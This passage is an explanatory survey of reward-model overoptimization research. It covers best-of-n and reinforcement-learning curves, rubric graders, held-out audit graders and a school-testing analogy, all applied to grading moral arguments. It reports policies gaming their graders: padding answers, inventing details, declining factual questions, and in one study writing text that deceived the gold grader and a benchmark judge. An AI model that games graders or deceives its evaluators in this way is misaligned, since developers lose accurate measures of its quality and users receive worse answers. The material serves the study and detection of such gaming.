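The curve is quite flat near its peak, so stopping anywhere between 16 and 256 answers loses less than a tenth of the possible gain. By 60,000 answers, four-fifths of the gain has gone. This decline would not show in the training grader's score. Gao and colleagues found that score hard to model exactly, but it grew roughly in proportion to d, so it would nearly double between 43 and 60,000 answers.

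The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when the experiment was then extended to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data alone. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

With the same constants, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d of about 10.3, or a KL of about 106. Real runs would have different constants for the two methods, but the difference in scale is typical. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two.

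The paper also shows which answers best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the training grader picked a sponge. With 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold grader scored the tornado answer at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. With 30,000, the training grader picked a pothole. A pothole holds water but is hardly full of holes, yet the gold grader scored it at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold grader therefore made mistakes too, even in the founding experiment.

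### Why the gold score turns down

Random error in the training grader can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing the highest-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances:

expected gold gain = training grader's gain × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

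If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the training score is real. The training score overstates the improvement, but more optimization keeps raising the gold score.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike any that the training grader had learned from. In their example, a grader trained on data where longer answers were always better may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers much longer than is useful. Token objections could work the same way. A grader that learned from ordinary human writing to treat them as a sign of care would keep rewarding them after a policy started adding one to every answer.

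### What moves the peak

Larger training graders gave higher peaks and slower declines. With reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit the results for every grader size with the same α, varying only β, so a bigger grader mainly made the policy's gains last longer.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, graders of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped considerably, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. There was weak evidence that graders with equal error on the held-back comparisons were equally robust to optimization, whatever their size. If this were reliable, a developer could predict a grader's robustness from an ordinary accuracy test, but later experiments provide evidence against it.

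Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between the training and gold scores.

A KL penalty did not measurably change the best gold score at a given KL. It stopped the policy from moving further along the same curve, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

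They also used the formula to estimate how much a developer gains by training a new grader on fresh labels as the policy changes. If the constants stay the same each time, dividing the same total distance among k graders adds βd log k to the final gold score. The fresh labels have to come from the gold standard, so this remedy isn't available without one.

### The same curve without a separate grader

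Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related algorithms train the policy without a separate grader. The policy learns from pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization also occurs with these algorithms. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such algorithms and seven strengths of KL control. GPT-4 was the stand-in gold grader and compared each summary with one written by a person.

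With all three algorithms, quality showed the same rise and then fall. Under looser KL control, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, trained with the algorithm IPO, hardly deteriorated at all. In these algorithms the policy learns the preferences itself, without a separate grader, so a small policy probably has the same weakness as a small grader. That would explain why size mattered here, despite the finding that policy size matters little.

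Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't settle which equation describes it.

For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the training accuracy on preference pairs had much relationship to how often GPT-4 preferred the summaries, so these statistics gave little warning of overoptimization. GPT-4's preference for the summaries still rose and then fell after correcting for length, so the models must have been exploiting more than length.

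### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If a grader learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its start, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

The reasoning treats optimization as picking the best item from a set. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m random answers lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and gives a developer no information about the others, so no policy can gain more than it would by finding the best of those 2M. The KL limit separately caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. The lower of the two limits determines the result. When K is well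 below log M, the developer is leaving some of the information in the data unused, and when K is well above it, further optimization can only exploit the grader's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that concerns data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold grader and trained smaller graders, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n achieved with each smaller grader. For the smallest grader size, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't really distinguish the two logarithmic forms at that size. With larger graders and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log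 M.

If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by only 12%. Collecting more expert judgments of moral arguments would then be a slow way to make heavy optimization safe. However, Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or with policies that change through training.

When they tested the curve on preference labels with random noise that reversed about a third of them, it still fitted well, though less tightly. Moral disagreement, unlike this noise, does not average out as data accumulate. If half the experts think a promise of silence should nearly always be kept, more data will only measure that split more precisely.

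### A plateau in place of a fall

The gold score does not always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the experiment in October 2026 with policies and training graders of 1 to 2 billion parameters. For the gold standard they averaged two larger reward models, and they checked it against judges from other model families, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. They measured how much of the training grader's gain was unsupported:

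unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold score ÷ gain in training score)

Both gains are in standard deviations. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the unsupported share was between 41% and 66%, but the gold score had only leveled off, not fallen. In one run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the training score continued to rise. With best-of-n, the gold score did not rise and then fall for n up to 256. Better-trained graders again did better. With 64 answers to choose from, the unsupported share was 42% for graders trained on 5,000 comparisons and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

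Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse, and the gold score fell further in an exploratory run with a looser penalty. A plateau makes overoptimization harder to detect, because a flat second curve is easier to attribute to harmless causes than a falling one.

The policies learned different bad habits depending on the grader. When asked about 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns, policies trained against one grader invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Policies trained against the other invented details much less often, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, mostly by explaining how to look up the answer. The two graders had almost identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, at 79.8%, so their accuracy could not be used to predict which bad habit policies would learn from each.

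Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible curves for best-of-n. True quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. They also state a theorem that the curve turns at most once, whatever the true reward looks like, but this is too strong. Suppose an answer is good if the training grader ranks it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and is bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-n selects a good answer is:

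0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, drops to 5% at n = 45, and rises again to 63% at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once going up the training grader's ranking. That condition is plausible for many graders, but checking it requires true scores, as does Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the best n.

### When the policy fools the gold standard

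Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once policies could actively manipulate a grader, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues reported an experiment in which a policy manipulated its grader.

The stand-in gold grader was gpt-oss-120b, the MoReBench grader, which reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller graders of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some were *non-reasoning graders*, which output a score immediately, while *reasoning graders* wrote out their thinking first. The reasoning graders were trained on the gold grader's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then with reinforcement learning. Liu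 and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these graders for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training grader and the gold grader scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

With non-reasoning graders, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training grader, while the gold score again rose and then fell steeply. Larger graders raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, whereas Wang and colleagues found a plateau.

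Liu and colleagues also had the gold grader write a rubric for each prompt. A non-reasoning grader with 14 billion parameters used these rubrics both while learning to grade and while training the policy. The rubrics brought this grader's scores closer to the gold grader's on ordinary answers, but the policies still gamed it. *Rubric Dropout* found that the gold scores of policies trained on medical rubrics similarly rose and then fell, peaking around step 240 of 600.

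With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policy had learned to write text that misled graders about the quality of its answers, instead of doing what users had asked. It did this consistently in more than 100 outputs they inspected, although the curves alone suggested that overoptimization had been solved. The gold grader's instructions already included a warning about answers written to trick it into giving a high score, and several rewordings didn't fix the problem.

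The deception also worked on a grader that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. On its creative-writing prompts, a policy trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning grader that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's harder, more technical prompts, the first policy scored only 39.1%, while the second scored 86.2%.

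Liu and colleagues varied the reasoning graders to find out what made the difference. The next table combines several of their results. It reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect.

| Training grader | Agreement with gold grader on ordinary answers | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Falls |
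| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, never shown the gold grader's reasoning | 86.0 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, very brief reasoning | 79.9 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, full method | 85.9 | Rises through deception |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, full method | 89.3 | Rises through deception |

Agreement with the gold grader on ordinary answers did not predict what would happen in training. The grader with rubrics agreed with the gold grader most, but the policies trained against it still declined. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader agreed slightly less than the larger grader that had never seen the gold grader's reasoning, yet only the smaller one produced the late surge. The validation of MoReBench has the same weakness, in that it does not show what would happen in training.

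Liu and colleagues conclude that learning from the gold grader's reasoning is essential to a reasoning grader's success under that standard. A likely explanation is that a grader trained to reproduce this reasoning also reproduces its weak points, so a policy that learns to fool the copy can fool the original too. If so, making a training grader more like the gold standard makes the gold standard less able to detect when a policy is exploiting those weak points. Copying can't fully explain the result, however, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled, and it was not the model they copied.

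### What carries over to moral arguments

None of these experiments involved grading moral arguments, but they show what a developer should expect. The training score doesn't indicate when gaming begins. A second curve may rise and then fall or level off, and either pattern is a reason to examine the arguments more closely from that point on.

Gaming can also begin late. A developer who compared only the first 500 steps of Liu and colleagues' reasoning-grader runs with the starting policy would have missed the surge. But many of Rafailov and colleagues' runs peaked within a quarter of one pass through the data, so the safest course is to score every saved checkpoint. This need not take much compute. Wang and colleagues scored answers to 500 prompts every 10 steps, or about 30,000 answers in a 600-step run, while training used about 307,000.

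With that many checkpoints, some will score unusually high by chance, and the scores after them will look like a decline. In simulations where quality never fell, Wang and colleagues found that subtracting the final score from the highest one gave an average "loss" of 0.09 standard deviations. Averaging the scores of neighboring checkpoints first reduced it to 0.02. A developer should average scores this way before treating a small dip as evidence of gaming.

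The fitted constants do not carry over to other setups, because they depend on the grader, its training data and the method of optimization. Small errors in them can also move the predicted peak a long way. In the formula for reinforcement learning, changing β from 0.3 to 0.25 while α stays at 1 moves the peak from a KL of about 106 to about 403. To fit α and β for moral arguments, a developer would need the true scores, which are missing.

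No amount of KL is safe in every setting either. In Wang and colleagues' runs, policies ended between 112 and 261 nats from their starting point with little or no fall in the gold score. But *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a model trained for legal reasoning fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 held-out questions between steps 15 and 45, at a logged KL below 0.01. The sample is small, but by the end of training accuracy on a larger set of 320 had fallen by 43 percentage points. Training software often logs KL per token, while Wang and colleagues' figures are for whole answers, so the KL values may not be on the same scale.

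More fundamentally, KL is a poor guide because it measures how much a policy has changed, not whether the change is good. Suppose the starting policy ends 30% of its arguments with the token sentence from Dana's case, and only 1% of them point out that Sam may hide his next seizure. If training makes the policy always add the token sentence and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is −log 0.3, or 1.2 nats. If training makes it always raise the point about Sam, the divergence is −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats. A limit of 2 nats would allow the gaming and block the improvement.

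Finally, a second curve that never bends doesn't prove that the arguments are getting better. The gold grader in Liu and colleagues' experiment was far larger than the graders it trained, and its scores rose fastest when the policy was deceiving it. A stronger model judging moral arguments could fail in the same way, with no outside standard to correct it. Liu and colleagues discovered the deception by reading the outputs, which was easy because the policy had plainly not done what users asked. But a moral argument that exploits its grader's flaws may still look like a good answer.

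## Comparing the training grader with graders kept out of training

A developer without a gold standard can still score a policy's arguments with a grader held out of training. American schools have relied on this kind of check for decades. States reward and sanction schools based on their own exams, which gives teachers good reason to raise scores by any means available. A federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), samples students in every state, and very little depends on their scores.

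### State exams and an audit test

Kentucky designed KIRIS, its state exam in the early 1990s, to measure similar skills to NAEP, so scores on the two tests should have moved together. But between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS and fell slightly on NAEP. The Harvard education researcher Daniel Koretz called the state gains "bogus", as Cech reported in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* (2008). *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that Kentucky's teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

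Texas had a larger and more famous case. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) reports that fourth-grade reading scores on the state exam rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the group of students. On NAEP, they rose by only 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color, and scores also rose in the rest of the country.

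Klein and colleagues trusted NAEP as a benchmark partly because the people who administer it have no stake in the results. It can also cover more material than one student could get through, because each student answers only a sample of the questions. Students may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them, but this doesn't distort the trend if their effort stays about the same from year to year. Similarly, a harsh held-out grader can be useful for measuring trends if it stays about equally harsh throughout training.

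For anyone training a model, the most relevant cause of inflated scores is predictability. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz argued that scores can inflate even on an exam that covers exactly the right material, because teachers learn to predict its content, format and scoring. Texas wrote new questions every year but kept the format and content very similar. A rubric and a grader that stay fixed throughout training are even more predictable.

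A gap between two tests doesn't show which one is wrong. Klein and colleagues quote a warning from the testing researcher Robert Linn: "Divergence of trends does not prove that NAEP is right". NAEP scores can also change for reasons other than what students have learned. Kentucky's average in fourth-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but schools were leaving more students out of the test at the same time, according to NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for NAEP.

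*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) supports a milder version of Koretz's claim. It uses hundreds of state trends since 2009 to estimate that state exams overstate NAEP gains by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. It also finds that only about half of the variation in two-year NAEP trends was real, because NAEP tests a fairly small sample of students in each state. State exams test nearly everyone, so their trends are biased but precise, and combining them with NAEP trends can give a better estimate than NAEP alone.

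A developer can't copy this correction because it relies on an average bias measured over many past trends, and a training run is a single trend with its own bias. Noise is a problem here too. A held-out grader that scores a few dozen arguments per checkpoint may produce a curve that fluctuates more than the arguments' quality does.

The held-out grader also has to be kept out of developers' incentives, which is difficult. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2026) describes even the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as "low-stakes, but not no-stakes". If a developer uses the held-out grader to choose the highest-scoring of 30 checkpoints, this is much like best-of-n selection with n = 30. The grader's score for the chosen checkpoint will tend to be too high, and another grader that played no part in the choice would give a fairer estimate.

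### Regrading with the same rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues built this kind of audit into their training runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the training grader, and the other used GPT-oss-120b, the much stronger model that graded MoReBench.

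Every 25 steps, a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel played no part in training but used the same rubrics as the training grader. Because the answers, criteria and weights were the same, any difference between the two scores has to come from the graders.

To find out what the policy was currently learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at *newly credited* criteria, the ones that the training grader marks as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier. They call the share of wrong credits among these the exploitation rate:

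exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training grader newly credits three criteria, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. All three panel members reject the criterion worth 3, two reject the one worth 2, and none rejects the one worth 1. The exploitation rate is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. The criterion worth 2 doesn't count toward the rate because one panel member accepted it, so the measure is lenient toward the training grader. If a majority vote were enough to reject a criterion, the rate would be 5 ÷ 6, or 83%.

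| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, the panel judged that most of the new credit the policy was gaining was undeserved. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise in undeserved credit, so the main policy's small size doesn't explain it.

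The exploitation rate is a ratio, however, so it can rise just because real improvement slows. If 39 of 100 points of new credit are wrong at an early check and 13 of 20 are wrong at a late one, the rate rises from 39% to 65%, even though the policy is gaining less wrong credit. A developer therefore also needs to look at the panel's score. In the medical training run with the weak grader, this score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising.

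HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern with a different grader, GPT-4.1. The policy trained against the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is about 19%. The policy trained against the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

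The strength of this evidence depends on whether the panel is right when it disagrees with the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders' judgments with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. On macro-F1, the measure that Chiu and colleagues used for MoReBench's grader, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which is some reason to trust the panel over it. But GPT-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel's range. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits in the strong-grader runs, and some of those rejections may therefore have been mistakes.

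The experts' labels also covered answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against these graders. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as MoReBench's validation, and the panel's accuracy on a heavily optimized policy is still unknown.

### How graders get fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel had rejected and sorted them by what had gone wrong. The examples in the last column are invented and use possible criteria for Dana's case.

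| Error | Share | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 36.0% | The criterion makes several demands and the answer meets only some | "States an objection and answers it": the argument only states one |
| Reading in | 34.6% | The grader supplies a claim or reason that the answer never gives | "Explains why the promise matters": the argument only says that promises are important |
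| Loose matching | 29.4% | The grader accepts a related idea, or anything on the right topic | "Considers that Sam may hide his next seizure": the argument says that Sam may be upset |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of error types, and the mix hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors come from basic limits of rubric grading rather than one model's quirks. They may be right, but GPT-5.4 described every error and a smaller model of the same family sorted the descriptions, which could make the two mixes look more alike than they are.

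Rubric writers can reduce partial credit by putting one demand in each criterion. Reading in is probably the most serious of the three for ethics, because a moral argument consists mostly of reasons. A grader that fills in a missing reason from its own knowledge gives the policy credit for reasoning the policy didn't provide.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Making three calls to frontier models for every answer at every checkpoint can be too expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that requires no outside grader, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it writes when given the rubric.

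At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers per question with the rubric in its prompt. The developer then calculates how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

Suppose a typical token in these answers has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is log(0.40 ÷ 0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap narrows to −0.11. A gap of zero would mean the policy writes the same way with or without the rubric.

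In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise fast and then level off will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end. For the three sizes of medical policy trained against the weak grader, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training grader's peak.

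These results are impressive for a measure that needs so few resources. This is probably because a policy with the rubric in its prompt tries to meet the criteria properly, while a policy trained against a lenient grader drifts toward text that only appears to meet them. But the measure depends on the rubric being sound. If the policy responds to "considers an objection" by adding a token sentence, then learning to add that sentence without the rubric will also narrow the gap.

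### Judging the answers without the rubric

To look for gaps in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared final answers from the medical policy trained against the strong grader with the starting model's answers on 500 questions. The same three-model panel judged every pair twice, once with the rubrics and once without. Without the rubrics, it rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five general qualities and then overall.

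With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without them, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Leaving out ties, the two methods picked the same winner on only 27.8% of questions, well below what two coin tosses would manage. The rubric-free ratings show where the trained policy lost:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
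| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The self-internalization gap did not reveal this. In the strong-grader runs, it kept narrowing until the end, as expected if the policy was steadily getting better at following the rubric.

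Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what rubrics usually reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6% goes to criteria that reward it for being correct or for leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble is nearly impossible.

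The policy improved on the presence criteria, which carried more weight, going from meeting 27.6% of them to 42.5%. On the absence criteria it slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which are easy to add. Specific factual claims, which require medical knowledge, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As they met more presence criteria, they contained more false claims, but there was almost no link with the *proportion* of claims that were false, so the policy seems to have added errors mainly by making more claims.

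The reversal is harder to interpret than the headline figures suggest, because the rubric-free judges also had instructions. Their prompt told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. It also asked them to rate conciseness and relevance separately before giving an overall score. The comparison was therefore between a standard that rewards coverage and one that penalizes padding. A patient would still have good reason to care about the fall in factual correctness, but the size of the overall loss depends partly on how much weight the prompt gave to brevity.

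The reversal was weaker on HealthBench questions. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of questions when it graded with HealthBench's rubrics, and the starting model on 57% when it graded without them. These rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller reversal consistent with that better balance. However, the trained policy's answers also grew less on these questions, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8, which could explain much of the difference. Nobody has reported an experiment that separates the two explanations by changing the balance of one set of rubrics and training on both versions.

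Training with a stronger grader reduced the loss of quality. In rubric-free ratings by GPT-5.4, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. MoReBench's rubrics are similarly lopsided, so a stronger grader would probably only partly solve the problem there too.

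### Can a biased grader bend the curve?

*Rubric Dropout* compared two graders throughout training. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was kept out of training. Every 20 steps, both graded the policy's answers to questions from outside the training set. With an 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. In science, Sonnet's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

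The medical decline is modest. The held-out score averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, only 3 points below its peak, and measuring from the peak exaggerates the loss because the peak is the highest of 30 measurements. The science decline is far too large for this exaggeration to matter. Neither result is fully independent of the one Mahmoud and colleagues reported, since both papers come largely from Scale AI and share a training grader and a collection of rubrics.

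A widening gap might mean only that the held-out grader is biased. *Rubric Dropout* rejects this explanation, arguing that a fixed bias shifts the held-out grader's whole curve up or down and can't make it fall while the training grader's curve rises. The argument is correct for a bias of constant size.

But a grader's bias can grow during training even if its scoring rule stays the same. Suppose the held-out grader deducts 0.01 for every bullet point, and the policy goes from 5 bullet points per answer to 25 while true quality rises by 0.10. The deduction increases from 0.05 to 0.25, so the held-out score falls by 0.10. The score from a training grader that ignores bullet points rises by 0.10. The two scores diverge as they would if the policy were gaming the training grader, even though the answers have improved.

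*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges this gap. Its conclusions hold if the bias is constant, but not if it varies with the kind of answer, so the paper also looks at which criteria failed and at the text of the answers. Criteria that asked for substantial content suffered first. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all the late science answers reached the length limit. Gaming is much the better explanation here, because an unfilled placeholder is a fault by any standard. A developer would have less evidence to go on if a policy wrote smooth, complete and slightly empty moral arguments.

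The remedy that gives the paper its name makes the rubric less predictable by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step before calculating the reward. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. With about half of the criteria removed, the average held-out score between steps 400 and 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best score during training hardly changed. The remedy slowed the decline but didn't stop it, as the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with about 22 without the remedy. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them one by one, which often leaves a near-duplicate that rewards the same shortcut.

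It isn't clear why this works. The paper shows that, before the scores in a group are standardized, random removal changes only the scale of the expected reward signal. The benefit therefore has to come from added noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. The token sentence is such a case, since it satisfies only the objection criterion. But the answered revision also beats the original only on that criterion, so with Dana's five-item rubric the noise would hold back good and bad revisions equally. The method can favor the better argument only if the rubric rewards it on several criteria.

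### Both comparisons applied to Dana's promise

Suppose an early checkpoint writes the original argument about Dana and a later one writes either the token revision or the answered revision. The training grader gives the original 0.7 and either revision 1.0, only because the revisions also meet the criterion "considers an objection", which has a weight of 3.

| Later argument | Panel's score if "considers" means "engages with" | Panel's score if a mention is enough | Careful judge without a rubric |
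|---|---|---|---|
| Token revision | Stays at 0.7 | Rises to 1.0 | No better than the original |
| Answered revision | Rises to 1.0 | Rises to 1.0 | Better than the original |

The exploitation rate for the token revision is 100% (3 ÷ 3) if every panel member requires engagement, and 0% if even one accepts a mention. A low exploitation rate on moral rubrics may therefore mean only that the criteria are vague enough for almost anything to pass.

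The rubric-free comparison separates the two revisions if the judge is careful. In medicine, the difference was fairly easy to spot because the trained policy's answers had nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. One empty sentence at the end of a decent argument is much harder to notice. A judge comparing one pair at a time also cannot see that the same sentence ends the arguments about euthanasia and tax evasion.

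### When philosophers disagree about the verdict

Rubric-free judgment has a further problem in ethics, because the judge can reward an argument for its conclusion. Suppose training doesn't change the quality of a policy's reasoning, but in 30 of 100 dilemmas it switches the policy's recommendation to the more cautious option. A judge who always favors caution will prefer the later argument in those 30 cases and should split the other 70 about evenly. The later checkpoint then wins about 65 of the 100 comparisons, and a developer would probably report an improvement. If training had made the policy bolder, the same judge would have favored the earlier checkpoint, and the developer would probably have reported a decline.

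As a precaution, evaluators can compare only arguments that reach the same conclusion and report separately how often the conclusion changed. In this example, the 70 matched pairs would correctly show no improvement. But matching can exclude the best evidence, such as the answered revision, which recommends something different from the original.

When the two arguments in a pair reach different conclusions, a developer could use judges with opposing moral views and count an improvement only when both prefer the later argument. A judge who thinks Dana must keep her promise and one who thinks she should ring the doctor tonight may still agree that the answered revision deals with a difficulty the original overlooked. Their agreement is much stronger evidence of improvement than either verdict alone. This method would miss improvements that only one side can appreciate, and prompting a model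 to take a moral view may change its opinions without changing the kind of writing it prefers.

Opposing judges won't always agree about the reasoning either. Someone who believes a confidence must be kept unless a particular, identifiable person is in danger will not accept "a death is worse than a broken confidence" as a sufficient reason, however well it is presented. Someone who thinks only consequences matter may accept it as it stands. Both have read the argument correctly, but they disagree about what counts as a good reason.

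The medical judges had a firmer basis for their verdicts because they could count false claims. A judge of a moral argument can still check a few things, including whether it gets the facts about seizures and driving right, whether it contradicts itself, and whether its reply to an objection contains a reason. Rubric-free verdicts deserve the most weight when they rest on points like these, which even a philosopher who thinks Dana should keep silent can check.

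## When independent graders agree on wrong answers

A held-out grader can't reveal gaming if it makes the same mistakes as the training grader. Researchers can't count those shared mistakes for moral arguments, but they can in a subject with an answer key. They train a policy, or select among its answers, with a *reference-free* grader, which sees the question and the policy's answer but no correct solution. They keep the answer key out of every prompt and reward and use it only to measure accuracy. The policy can't deceive the answer key, as a policy did with the stand-in gold grader. If the pass rate rises and accuracy doesn't, the policy has become better at getting wrong answers accepted.

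### Wrong answers that became more convincing

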